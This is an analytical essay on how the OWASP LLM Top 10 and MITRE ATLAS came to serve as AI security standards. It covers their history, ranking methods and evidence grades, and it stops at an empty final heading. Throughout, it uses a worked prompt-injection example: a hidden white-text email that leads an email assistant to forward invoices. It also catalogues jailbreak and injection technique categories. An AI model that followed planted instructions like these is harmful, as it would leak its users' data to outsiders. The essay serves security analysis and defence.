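# Why the OWASP and MITRE ATLAS catalogues function as de facto AI security standards

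## What the two catalogues are and the older lists they follow

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. Volunteers do most of the work, and OWASP (2010) counted even its board members among them. MITRE is a not-for-profit research organisation in the United States that runs federally funded research centres. Each publishes a catalogue of the ways AI systems fail or are attacked. OWASP's is the Top 10 for LLM Applications (the OWASP LLM Top 10), a ranked list of security risks in software built on large language models (LLMs), which produce text in response to a prompt. MITRE's is ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, a knowledge base of attackers' goals and methods. Neither organisation can make a company follow its catalogue, but governments cite both, and vendors and auditors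 sort their findings by the catalogue numbers.

### One attack, two entries

Both catalogues list prompt injection. Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that reads incoming email and drafts replies. An outsider sends an email with hidden instructions, written in white text on a white background, to forward the latest invoices to another address. The model receives the company's instructions and the outsider's as one stream of text, and it may follow the outsider's.

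Prompt injection is LLM01:2026, the first risk in the 2026 edition of the OWASP LLM Top 10. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) defines it as input from a legitimate or malicious user that changes the model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. After the definition, an entry covers attack scenarios and mitigations. According to the online summary *AISec OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025*, the 2025 version listed consequences (leaked data, unauthorised use of connected tools, arbitrary commands in connected systems) and then numbered mitigations. One of these, "Constrain model behavior", means writing the limits into the model's standing instructions. For the 2026 edition, OWASP (2026) also mapped the risks to ATLAS, to documents from NIST, the US standards institute, and to CWE, a numbered list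 of types of software flaw.

MITRE files the attack as technique AML.T0051, "LLM Prompt Injection". MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file behind the catalogue, has an adversary crafting malicious prompts that cause an LLM to act in unintended ways, and it divides the technique into three:

- Direct (AML.T0051.000): the attacker types the prompt as a user of the system.
- Indirect (AML.T0051.001): the attacker plants it in a website, database or other source that the model later reads. The invoice email belongs here.
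- Triggered (AML.T0051.002): the prompt takes effect when a user does something or an event occurs in the victim's environment. MITRE added this one in November 2025, mainly with AI agents in mind.

Each technique also has a date of creation, the kinds of AI it applies to and a grade for the evidence behind it, which from lowest to highest is Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) explains that a technique can be graded Feasible if it has worked in a research or academic setting. Prompt injection as a whole and direct prompt injection are both graded Realized, while indirect prompt injection is graded Demonstrated.

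The rest of an ATLAS entry consists of links to related items, such as tactics and mitigations. PromptRiskDB's *LLM Prompt Injection*, a third-party view of the data, lists AML.T0051 under the tactic Execution with six mitigations. Each mitigation has its own number. PromptRiskDB's *Direct*, for example, lists AML.M0024, AI Telemetry Logging, as a defence against direct prompt injection.

The two definitions differ slightly. OWASP's covers a legitimate user who derails a chatbot by accident, whereas MITRE's requires an adversary. OWASP catalogues what can go wrong with an application, while MITRE catalogues what an attacker does. OWASP's entry is also broader. According to the security vendor Invicti (2026), LLM01:2026 has expanded to include attacks that cross from one medium to another, injections that persist in a model's memory, and the damage an injected agent can do. MITRE divides related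 techniques into many separate, narrower entries, including hiding a prompt from filters (AML.T0068), prompts that copy themselves into the model's output (AML.T0061), and jailbreaks, which get a model to drop its safety behaviour (AML.T0054).

### A ranking and a matrix

The whole OWASP list fits on a card. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* gives the 2026 edition in rank order:

1. Prompt injection
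2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency (the model can do more than its task needs)
4. Supply chain
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the databases from which a model retrieves text)
10. Improper output handling

OWASP published the first edition of its catalogue in 2023 and the second for 2025. The third edition kept all ten categories from the second, reordered eight and renamed one. OWASP ranks the categories mainly by a vote of practitioners, and in 2026 it also used incident data for the first time.

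ATLAS is an unranked matrix, with the attacker's goals (tactics) as columns and the methods for reaching each goal (techniques) listed underneath. Mitigations and case studies are linked to the techniques. EC-Council, a company that trains and certifies security staff, puts the current totals at 16 tactics, 170 techniques, 35 mitigations and 57 case studies. Each case study describes one attack as a sequence of techniques. In one that MITRE (2023) mentions, attackers deceived the facial recognition system of a foreign tax authority, causing losses of more than $77 million.

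The two formats suit different jobs. A developer with only an afternoon can start at the top of a ranking. The matrix is for someone reconstructing or planning an attack. In the invoice case, an indirect injection (AML.T0051.001) leads to AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053), since the assistant has to use its mail tool, and the attack ends under the tactic Exfiltration. The matrix does not show the developer which of 170 techniques to worry about first.

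OWASP (2025) released a second AI list, the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, on 10 December 2025, with input from more than 100 contributors. It covers AI agents, which are systems that plan and act through software tools. Its entries run from ASI01, agent goal hijack, to ASI10, rogue agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists a named exploit or incident for six of the ten.

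### What counts as a standard

A formal standard is a document adopted by a recognised standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), under written rules on who may take part, how participants reach consensus and how dissenters can appeal. A de facto standard does not go through such a procedure and is a standard only because people follow it as one.

OWASP calls its original Top 10, for web applications, an awareness document, meaning that it tells people which risks exist but sets no requirements that a system can pass or fail. Requirements usually concern controls, which are measures meant to prevent, limit or detect a risk. Taking the mail tool away from the invoice assistant would be a control.

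A non-binding document can gain force when a binding one cites it, and how much it gains depends on the type of citation. A normative reference makes the cited text part of what the reader must do, while an informative reference only points to it. For a while, this distinction determined whether online shops had to change their software when a group of volunteers finished a new edition of the web Top 10.

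### How the web Top 10 entered the card industry's rules

OWASP's web Top 10 dates from 2003. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) followed at the end of 2004. Card companies wrote it and impose it by contract on merchants and anyone else who handles card data. It is therefore not strictly a formal standard either, but a merchant who wants to take cards has little choice but to comply.

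Version 1.0 of Visa's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2004) required companies, under requirement 6.5, to develop web software based on secure coding guidelines "such as" OWASP's. It gave OWASP's web address and the title of its list, "The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Vulnerabilities", then set out that year's ten entries as sub-items, from unvalidated input to insecure configuration management. Companies could therefore follow other guidelines, but they still had to cover the ten vulnerabilities on OWASP's list.

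Nobody at OWASP seems to have arranged this. Andrew van der Stock, who was then revising the OWASP Guide, a longer manual for developers, had seen a draft while discussing his section on card handling with Visa. In *PCI*, van der Stock (2005) told a mailing list that he had not realised the final text was out until he saw a colleague's post. He responded by bringing his manual into line with the card industry's wording.

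Then, in July 2005, MasterCard ordered the scanning companies it had certified to test web applications against the OWASP ten, according to SC Media's *Shedding some light on PCI DSS*. They received a revision letter the following March. On the same mailing list, one participant was already calling the adoption dangerous because inexperienced companies would use the Top Ten as a testing yardstick, and a company that got hacked would announce that it had passed. Ali replied in *OWASP Top Ten* that merchants must follow PCI DSS, but that OWASP does not and cannot require anything of any website, so nobody could use its list as a scapegoat.

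Ali was right about OWASP's powers, but the card industry could enforce security requirements itself. By December 2005, an OWASP volunteer was starting a project to write a separate set of web security standards for sites that take cards. According to the announcement, preserved in a reply by lyal (2005), *New OWASP project*, the card companies planned to make compliance with the Top Ten a condition of passing a scan or audit.

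A list copied into a rule can go out of date. OWASP published a new edition in 2007, but the wording of requirement 6.5 in force that July, reproduced in the blog post *Application Security* (2007), still opened with the items from the old one. The card industry then tried another approach through the PCI Security Standards Council, the joint body that by then managed its standards. In version 1.2.1 of the *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Data Security Standard* (2009), the Council noted under 6.5 that the listed vulnerabilities were current in "the OWASP guide" at the time of publication, but that if OWASP updated the guide, "the current version must be used for these requirements".

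That is a normative reference with no fixed date, and Coates (2009) explained the effect in *PCI Requirements Soon Change Per New OWASP Top 10*. OWASP was about to show a release candidate of its next edition at a conference in Washington. The candidate would change nothing for merchants because it was not an official release. The final version would supersede the ten sub-items on publication, and compliance with PCI DSS would "immediately" require defences against the new list. No one at the card companies would have to approve the change. The standard's wording was also imprecise, since "the OWASP guide" was strictly the name of van der Stock's manual, but Coates took it to mean the Top 10.

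OWASP published a new edition in 2010, and the Council rewrote the note in October of that year. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS Requirements and Security Assessment Procedures*, version 2.0 (2010), described the listed vulnerabilities as current with "industry best practices" and gave the OWASP Guide, the SANS Institute's CWE Top 25 and CERT's secure coding rules as examples of those practices. Companies still had to keep up with current practice, but a new OWASP edition no longer changed their obligations by itself. The sub-items also no longer matched OWASP's list. There were now nine, including one that covered any vulnerability the company itself had ranked as high.

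Later versions of PCI DSS still did not make the OWASP list itself binding. SC Media reports that PCI DSS 4.0 cites the list several times as a reference model. Under the version 4.0.1 wording reproduced in WithPCI's *Requirement 6.4.1*, a review of a public web application must cover, at a minimum, the common software attacks in the standard's own requirement 6.2.4.

The web Top 10 got its force from the card companies, which needed a short text about web flaws in 2004 and used OWASP's existing list for a purpose OWASP had not written it for. Six years later they withdrew most of that force, but the list kept its reputation. The same SC Media article calls the Top Ten the optimal testing framework for web applications, a much stronger claim than OWASP itself makes.

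### The companion that OWASP wanted people to test against

Van der Stock wrote the 2007 edition and told Pivot Point Security (2020) that he had put a warning at the front: "This is not a standard; please don't use it as such." People used it as one anyway, and he blamed the format, because a list of ten is so approachable that readers conclude those ten things are all they have to do.

OWASP responded with a second document, the ASVS. The one-page handout *Application Security Verification Standard* (2009) introduced it as the first standard OWASP had published and contrasted it with the Top Ten, which the handout described as an awareness tool. The ASVS is a long list of requirements for web applications, graded in levels of rigour and written so that a tester can establish whether an application meets each one. Van der Stock advised anyone past the beginner's stage to drop the Top Ten,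 start on ASVS level 1 and work up.

OWASP's advice on using the 2021 Top 10 as a standard gives two examples of why the list makes a poor test. Most forms of testing can't detect insecure design, because the flaw lies in the designers' decisions rather than in any single line of code. For logging and monitoring, a tool that reads source code can detect that logging is absent, but an assessor has to interview staff and review a sample of past incidents to find out whether the logs catch a serious breach and whether anyone acts on them. OWASP calls the Top 10 the "bare minimum" for penetration testing, code review and coding standards, and endorses the ASVS for all three without qualification. For makers of testing tools, OWASP accepts only the ASVS and discourages any claim to cover the whole Top 10 "because it's simply untrue".

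By then, tool makers had been using the list to market their products for years. In a paper from the time of PCI DSS 1.2, Tenable described its Nessus scanner as performing web application audits specific to the OWASP Top 10 and to PCI DSS, and said that most of the companies authorised to scan for the card industry used Nessus.

OWASP has not been consistent either about whether its list is a standard. In the 2017 edition, OWASP (2017) observed that the list "has become the de facto application security standard", wrote the entries "in a testable way" to help adoption, and recommended the ASVS to large and high-performing organisations "if a true standard is required". The OWASP project page still calls the list a "reference standard" in one paragraph and a "standard awareness document" in another. The categories have also widened. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), written from a penetration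 tester's point of view, notes that half of them now cover more than 30 CWE flaw types each, that OWASP no longer presents the list as testable, and that a customer who orders a test "according to the Top 10" is making a mistake. Customers evidently still order such tests, since NVISO saw a need to write this in 2026.

### How ATT&CK became the common vocabulary

MITRE ATLAS follows MITRE's older ATT&CK, a knowledge base of how people attack ordinary computer systems that has been public for more than a decade. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the part of ATT&CK covering company networks alone contained 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, along with records on 178 attacker groups and 842 pieces of software.

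It is useful mostly because each technique has a number. Phishing, for example, is T1566. If two security firms investigate separate break-ins that both began with a deceptive email, each can write T1566 in its report, and a reader can see that the attacks started the same way without interpreting either firm's prose. A detection product can attach the same numbers to its alerts. A buyer can then compare the techniques reported in attacks on its industry with those the product detects, and look for gaps. In an announcement by MITRE (2026), Krysta Horocofsky of the threat intelligence company Recorded Future names these uses: classifying what adversaries do, assessing gaps, and communicating with other defenders.

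A shared vocabulary like ATT&CK becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Vendors add its technique numbers to their alerts because products without them are harder to compare with competitors, and analysts then learn the numbers because the products display them. MITRE says that organisations now rely on ATT&CK either directly or through their security technologies, and cites a 2022 survey in which more than 80% of North American organisations called it "critical" or "very important" to their security operations strategy. MITRE does not name the analyst firm behind the survey. Because the question was about importance, the figure is decent evidence that ATT&CK is widely used, but it does not show that its users are safer. ATT&CK spread without a card industry requirement, because security teams and vendors found it useful to have the same names for things.

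### What the AI catalogues inherited

ATLAS began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE built with Microsoft and others. It took its present name in 2021, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. At the launch, MITRE (2021) listed 16 tactics and noted that 14 of them came from ATT&CK. The count has changed since then, but the July 2026 data again has 16 tactics, 14 of which link to the matching ATT&CK tactic. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. Anyone who could read the ATT&CK matrix could therefore read most of ATLAS on first sight. Even the numbering is similar, with phishing listed as T1566 in ATT&CK and AML.T0052 in ATLAS.

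MITRE also adapted its existing software for ATLAS. By July 2022 readers could download each case study as a layer file for the ATLAS Navigator, which highlights the study's techniques on the matrix (MITRE, 2022). In early 2023 the ATLAS team released plugins that added AI attacks to CALDERA, a MITRE program that security teams already used to rehearse intrusions. Microsoft, which had helped build ATLAS, is quoted in MITRE's 2023 leaflet calling it the "de facto Rosetta Stone" of AI security.

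A tool can include a technique for a while before its entry is filled in. MITRE also maintains D3FEND, a catalogue of defensive measures linked to attack techniques. Its page for AML.T0051, *LLM Prompt Injection*, gives a definition, but the relationships section contains only a notice that no artifacts exist for this technique yet and an invitation to contribute some.

ATLAS also differs from ATT&CK in the evidence it accepts. MITRE describes ATT&CK as grounded in real-world observations. ATLAS uses those too, but it also accepts demonstrations by red teams, people who attack a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses, and its Feasible grade covers techniques that have worked only in research. This is sensible for a young field, since including only techniques already used against victims would leave the matrix with few entries. But readers who know from ATT&CK that a numbered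 technique is one attackers have been caught using will overestimate the evidence for some ATLAS techniques. The grades are meant to prevent this, and users have been able to filter the matrix by grade since a 2026 update that Cunningham (2026) announced.

The OWASP LLM Top 10 inherited a name that developers, buyers and auditors had known for twenty years, along with a format of ten ranked entries, each with a code that includes the year of the edition. A04:2021 was insecure design in web applications, and LLM01:2026 is prompt injection. Readers already knew how to use such a list, and they still treat it as a checklist, a habit OWASP spent years discouraging. Real Python says that security teams use the LLM list as a coverage checklist for threat modelling and red teaming. Even Idan Habler, a member of the core team behind OWASP's agentic list, said when it came out that a community with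 a common objective can "develop standards that the entire business can trust". As with web applications, the testable companion came later than the list. It is called the AISVS and is the AI counterpart of the ASVS.

The AI catalogues started with an audience and a set of tools that the older lists had taken years to acquire. Much of the trust in them dates from before anyone had tried them on an AI system, and none of it came from a review by a standards body.

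## How an entry gets into each catalogue

OWASP picks its ten risks by asking practitioners which ones matter most, and in 2026 it began to check their answers against a record of incidents. ATLAS is unranked. MITRE staff add a technique once someone has documented that it works, and they grade the evidence. Prompt injection is first on the OWASP list, although it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. In ATLAS it has the highest evidence grade, but that grade doesn't measure how common an attack is.

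### The vote: 2023 and 2025

The first OWASP list began with a brainstorm. Contributors had proposed more than 45 vulnerabilities by version 0.5 of the draft, OODA Loop reports, and they cut these to ten for version 1.0 in 2023. John Sotiropoulos, a member of the core group and then a security architect at the IT company Kainos, said they had tried to consider all the risks that LLM applications could raise. The team judged how critical each vulnerability was by its sophistication and its relevance to how people use LLM tools.

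Neither criterion measures how often something goes wrong, and in 2023 there was little to measure. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical at the time. He also recalled that prompt injection had seemed comparable to SQL injection, an older attack on databases that careful developers can largely avoid. He now thinks prompt injection is unavoidable. By his present view, the first contributors were right to rank it first but badly underestimated how hard it would be to fix. OODA Loop nevertheless introduced their list as the first industry standard for large language models.

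OWASP dated the second edition 18 November 2024 and named it for 2025. OWASP again ranked the entries by community vote alone, according to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), an article by a company that sells AI testing tools. The two new entries were system prompt leakage, in which an attacker extracts the developer's standing instructions to the model, and vector and embedding weaknesses. The notes to ITSPmagazine's *The 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs*, a podcast episode with Sandy Dunn and Rock Lambros, single out system prompt leakage as an emerging threat.

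The ranks in all three editions, under the names used in 2026, are as follows.

| Risk | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure | – | 7 | 8 |
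| Vector and embedding weaknesses | – | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 2 | 5 | 10 |

The OWASP list has exactly ten entries, so adding a new risk requires removing an old one. In 2025 OWASP added two entries and merged two from 2023 into others. It moved model theft, previously tenth, into unbounded consumption, reasoning that an attacker who can query a model without limit can also copy it. It split insecure plugin design, previously seventh, between excessive agency (what a tool may do) and supply chain (where the tool came from).

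Several entries also changed scope when OWASP renamed them. Unbounded consumption was called "model denial of service" in 2023 and covered attacks that overload a model. OWASP later widened it to include running up the victim's bill. Misinformation began as "overreliance", which meant users trusting the model too much, and OWASP redefined it as a fault in the model's output. A line in the table therefore doesn't always describe the same risk from one edition to the next. Unbounded consumption went from fourth to tenth and back up to sixth, and some of that movement may reflect voters' reactions to a new definition.

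A risk can fall steeply in the ranking without shrinking. Improper output handling, the failure to check a model's output before another program uses it, has dropped from second to tenth and last in three years, even though its scope grew in the 2026 edition. Advait Patel, who created OWASP's DockSec tool, told ReversingLabs that it dropped because everything above it had become more urgent. The ranking shows only how risks compare with each other, so the drop is not a reason for a company to relax its output checks.

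### What the 2026 edition added

For the third edition, the project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It then built classifiers to assign each record to a category. They could sort 6,639 records (86%), and the rest lacked enough detail. Wilson told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to factor into the decision.

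The practitioners' vote still made up three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data one-quarter. The project leaders said they chose these weights because the list is a consensus product and because one noisy year of data could wrongly override the judgement of hundreds of people. They said a quarter is enough to move an entry by a tier where opinion and evidence differ widely, but too little for imperfect data to rewrite the list. In OWASP (2026), the project's press release, Wilson describes the exercise as testing community expertise against real incidents. These weights make it a mild test, because the data can change the vote's result only where the two differ widely.

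Caution about the data was reasonable because vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in software that other people install. A malicious email that manipulates a company's private AI assistant will rarely get an entry. Harm databases have a different bias, since they collect cases where someone noticed the damage and made it public. How often a risk appears in the combined collection therefore depends partly on how many records came from each kind of source.

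It also depends on how wide the categories are. OWASP had candidates for new entries in 2026 and put all of them into existing ones:

- attacks hidden in images or audio went into prompt injection;
- swapped model files went into supply chain;
- fine-tuning that strips out a model's safety behaviour went into data and model poisoning;
- insecure code written by AI assistants went into improper output handling.

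According to Respan, OWASP said it avoided thin new categories because they would have splintered the list for no gain. That makes sense for a list people are supposed to remember. But a wide category collects more incidents than a narrow one, so whoever draws the boundaries has some influence over the incident quarter as well as the vote.

The new data had little to do with excessive agency's rise from sixth to third, although commentators have treated the rise as a finding from the incidents. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, says in OWASP's press release that expert judgement and the record agree most clearly on this risk. If they agree, the vote alone would have ranked it about third, so the incidents usefully support the voters' opinion but didn't change the result.

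Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, disputes the ranking. He argues that an AI system needs agency to find and fix its own security gaps, and that restricting it makes an organisation less secure: "The cure for excessive agency is more agency". Incident counts can't settle this dispute because they include failures by agents with too many permissions but not the failures that such agents prevented.

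OWASP was casual about publishing the new edition. Eric (2026) checked the site on 5 August for *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a Taiwanese series on AI security, and found a resource page dated 3 August with a cover dated 4 August. The project's main page still presented the 2025 edition as the latest. A week later, the publication date in the official PDF had changed to "to be determined". A contract that required compliance with "the current edition" would have been hard to interpret that week, though this makes no difference to a developer who wants advice.

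### Do the weights put prompt injection first?

Voters ranked prompt injection first, but OWASP acknowledges that it would not have made the top ten on raw incidents alone. It still came first overall, and the explanation depends on which figures OWASP multiplied by three-quarters and one-quarter.

The simplest reading is an average of ranks, in which the lowest result wins. Prompt injection would then score

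0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5.

Sensitive information disclosure finished second, and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes it as the only entry where vote and data fully agree. If it ranked second in both, it would score 2.0 and take first place. If excessive agency ranked third in both, it would score 3.0 and also finish ahead of prompt injection, which would come third.

The result doesn't depend much on those two assumptions. Whichever risk the voters ranked second would beat prompt injection if it ranked seventh or better by incidents, since 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 7 = 3.25. To beat a risk that ranked second on both measures, prompt injection would have needed to rank fourth or better by incidents.

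An average of scores could give a different answer, because scores preserve the size of a lead and ranks throw it away. Suppose that the project put both measures on a scale from 0 to 100, with these invented figures:

| | Vote | Incidents | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 100 | 10 | 77.5 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 70 | 80 | 72.5 |

Prompt injection now scores higher than information disclosure. It would lose if the voters had given information disclosure 80 instead of 70, since that would raise information disclosure's overall score to 80. In general, prompt injection wins only if its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit in the incidents. A landslide vote among practitioners could have given it that lead.

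People, rather than the formula, may have made the final decision. ReversingLabs reports the leaders as saying that the balance of the two weights determines every final ranking, but Invicti gives OWASP's explanation for the low incident count as the main reason prompt injection ranks first. If the formula had already put it first, that explanation would only be a comment on the data and would not have affected the ranking. If the leaders kept it first because the explanation convinced them, expert judgement counted for more than three-quarters in the case where it mattered most.

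The leaders' remark about tiers makes this harder to resolve, because the data were supposed to shift an entry when the gap was wide. The gap between first and below tenth is wide on any reading, yet prompt injection stayed first. The announced weights are compatible with that ranking but do not by themselves produce it. To explain it, a reader would need the voters' scores, the incident counts and the way OWASP put them on a common scale.

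### Strong defences or an overrated risk?

OWASP attributes the low public count to what it calls a defence effect. "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database", it says, as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, and so the count understates the risk. This could well be true. Banks that spend heavily on vaults have few vault robberies, but they still need the vaults. However, the count would also be low if teams were putting too much effort into defending against an exaggerated risk.

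Other evidence could show whether the count is low because defences work or because the risk is overrated. Companies that filter prompts keep logs of what they block. Those logs should contain many serious attempts and few successes if defences explain the low count, but few attempts if the risk is overrated. Comparing companies would also help. OWASP's argument is about mature teams, so if that argument is right, organisations that have spent little on defence should suffer injections regularly, and at least some of those cases should become public.

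Red teams offer a third check, since they don't have to wait for criminals to attack. If they regularly break in at well-defended companies, the defences can't be what keeps the count low. More likely, few attackers have tried or victims don't report attacks.

Some of what OWASP's own people say is hard to reconcile with the defence effect. The 2026 document tells developers to assume that the model will be fooled. Wilson says that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo explains that instructions and data reach the model through one channel, so every mitigation makes an attack less likely to succeed but none can rule it out. If models are so easy to fool, their resistance can't be what keeps incidents out of the databases.

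The two positions can be reconciled if the effective defences are outside the model. In the invoice example from the previous section, the hidden instructions might fool the assistant, but the mail system would refuse to send anything to an unknown address. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login software, describes such an outcome as having "turned a breach into a log entry". Nobody would report it publicly. On this view, injections often succeed but rarely cause harm. Companies could check this in their own records by comparing how often a model followed planted instructions with how often doing so caused harm.

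Well-known risks also don't all show the same pattern. Companies were protecting confidential data long before language models existed, and they spend heavily on it, yet the vote and the incidents match for sensitive information disclosure. Any explanation based on the defence effect has to account for why it hides injections but not leaks. Perhaps leaks are harder to keep quiet because privacy laws often require companies to report them.

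A more mundane explanation is how incidents are classified, which has nothing to do with defence. Suppose the invoice attack succeeds and somebody reports it. Prompt injection caused the incident, the assistant had more permissions than it needed, and confidential data leaked. A classifier that has to choose one category could defensibly choose any of the first three entries on the list. A short public report is likely to describe the leak in detail and may not mention how the attacker got in. Incidents caused by prompt injection would then be counted as leaks.

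A diagram in OWASP's document shows this overlap. As Eric describes it, the ten risks sit in three rings. The outer ring holds ways into a system, the middle ring holds four risks that amplify an attack (excessive agency, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling), and the centre holds the final impacts. A single attack can pass through all three rings, so ranking the ten risks by incident count partly means comparing causes with their effects.

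Someone could test the labelling explanation fairly easily by recording cause and consequence separately for a sample of the 6,639 incidents. A separate public dataset, PyPI's *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, already maps incidents to both the 2025 OWASP categories and ATLAS techniques. If many of its cases have the ATLAS number for prompt injection but an OWASP category for some other risk, then counting only one category per incident misses injections. The dataset couldn't test the defence effect, because it would also lack the attacks that good defences keep out of public view.

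The defence effect probably accounts for some of the gap, but OWASP infers it from spending and a low incident count, and the labelling problem would produce the same low count. Prompt injection could still belong in first place. Voters may have been judging how bad an attack could get and how hard it is to prevent, rather than how many had happened. That would be a good reason to rank it first, whether or not incidents are missing from the count.

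### Misinformation, the opposite case

Voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top by incident count. This was the widest gap on the list, and the entry finished seventh. OWASP's leaders asked readers to read this entry with particular care. They argue that a model's wrong answer now often triggers a tool call or a decision, and so becomes a wrong action. In Invicti's example, a coding assistant invents a critical vulnerability and files a ticket, and an engineer then spends three hours looking for the flaw.

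The weights make a large difference to misinformation's rank. For example, if it had ranked ninth by votes and second by incidents, its average rank would be 7.25 with OWASP's weights and 5.5 with equal weights. Invicti thinks seventh is probably still too low, and suggests that voters judged the risk by how people used LLMs in the past.

Another possibility is that the vote and the incident data measured different things. Patel says the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incidents reflect what has caused harm. Security practitioners mostly worry about attackers, and a model can produce misinformation without one. A database of AI harms is also likely to contain confident wrong answers, including many with minor consequences. Counting incidents gives an embarrassing chatbot reply the same weight as a stolen customer database, unless someone also scores the damage.

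OWASP's interpretation of the two gaps is harder to defend. It concluded that the data understated the risk of prompt injection, where the count was low, and that the voters understated the risk of misinformation, where the count was high. Each conclusion is plausible, but both raise the estimate of danger. A project that wanted to test its experts would decide before looking at the data which results would count against them. It could, for example, commit to moving any entry whose two ranks differ by more than five places, and to publishing its reasons for any exception.

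### How a technique gets into ATLAS

ATLAS doesn't rank its entries, so MITRE never had to compare prompt injection with misinformation. MITRE and Microsoft released ATLAS's predecessor, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, in October 2020, with contributions from companies including IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch. Microsoft described the starting entries as behaviours that the two organisations had vetted as effective against production machine-learning systems. MITRE kept this approach when it renamed the matrix ATLAS in 2021. It asks whether an attack works, and it can add as many techniques as pass that test.

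Much of the material in ATLAS now arrives through case studies. A contributor writes up an attack as a series of steps, matches each step to a tactic and a technique, and sends the case study to the ATLAS team at MITRE. The team decides, without a ballot, whether to publish it and whether the catalogue needs a new technique for a step that fits none of the existing ones. A small company can therefore get a technique into ATLAS with one well-documented attack, whereas under OWASP's procedure it would have to persuade many voters that the attack belongs among the ten worst.

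Case studies come in two types. An incident is an attack on a real victim, and an exercise is a test or a piece of research. The distinction largely corresponds to the evidence grades, which MITRE calls maturity levels:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** a red team or researchers have made it work against a realistic AI system.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

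The invoice attack would count as Feasible if a university group made it work on a model in the laboratory. It would move up to Demonstrated if a security company, with permission, got the same result against a commercial email assistant. It would become Realized when a criminal used it to steal invoices and somebody documented the theft.

One documented theft would be enough for the grade, and a thousand more wouldn't change it. The grade for prompt injection therefore can't resolve the disagreement between OWASP's voters and its incident data. It shows that attackers have used the technique against real targets, but not how often. ATLAS, like OWASP's incident collection, also depends on disclosure. If no victim discloses an attack, the technique stays at Demonstrated no matter how often criminals use it.

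A sub-technique can have a different grade from its parent technique. MITRE grades prompt injection as a whole as Realized, but the indirect form, which the invoice email uses, as only Demonstrated. A vendor that describes such an attack with the general number, AML.T0051, can truthfully say that the technique is Realized, and the customer will think the evidence is stronger than MITRE's grade for indirect injection supports.

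The 170 techniques in ATLAS include some that have worked only in research, and its 57 case studies include exercises, so neither number is a count of attacks on real victims. A security team that wants to know what criminals have done to AI systems can filter the matrix for Realized techniques, but will also need to read the incidents behind them, because the label doesn't show whether there was one victim or many.

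## Who decides, who pays and what formal consensus would add

Both OWASP AI lists come from one group inside OWASP, the GenAI Security Project. It began as the LLM Top 10 project and took its present name in March 2025, when the list became one of several initiatives the group runs. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM is now the GenAI Security Project* (2025) reports that it had by then attracted more than 600 contributing experts and over 130 companies, but few of those people have a binding vote.

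### OWASP's written rules

Anyone may contribute to the OWASP GenAI Security Project, with or without OWASP membership. According to the project's *Becoming a Project Contributor*, newcomers join its Slack channels, pick a working group and contact the group's leader to volunteer.

The OWASP GenAI Security Project makes most decisions by "lazy consensus". Under its *Project Governance*, any member can post a proposal, which passes if nobody objects during a waiting period of at least 72 hours. If discussion doesn't settle an objection, the decision moves up to the initiative's lead, then to the core team and finally to the board. Everyone may give an opinion in a vote, but only initiative leads, core team members and board members have binding votes.

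The board and the core team largely choose each other. The board appoints the core team's operational and technical leads. Both groups elect the board, by simple majority for two-year terms, and vote on new initiatives. Whoever leads an approved initiative can join the core team. The hundreds of other contributors have no vote in these decisions. At a meeting, 51% of the group makes a quorum and a simple majority decides, so a little over a quarter of the group can make a decision. The board may also rewrite the rules without consulting anyone else.

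The rules set no method for choosing or ranking the ten risks. Initiative leads define their own goals and deliverables, so the leaders of the 2026 edition could decide how much weight to give the incident data.

The OWASP Foundation, which oversees the project, has a more democratic board. According to OWASP's *Global Board*, it has seven members, elected by OWASP's membership, and it holds and records public meetings. The board decides which projects become "flagships", a rare mark of standing within OWASP. In February 2025 its vice chair, Springett, asked OWASP's project committee to review the GenAI project for promotion. A committee member answered that only the board could decide this, because of "strategic or political factors" that the committee couldn't judge. In *Flagship status for two AI projects*, Springett (2025) replied that evaluating such requests was part of the committee's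 job under its charter, suggested changing the charter, and said he would put the motion to the board himself.

OWASP announced the promotion a month later. Van der Stock, by then the foundation's director, said that flagship projects need a board vote "after a thorough evaluation". The board may well have done that evaluation. But the committee had dropped the written procedure when someone tried to use it, which left outsiders little to rely on. The promotion also helped make the list look official.

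### ATLAS is MITRE's to decide

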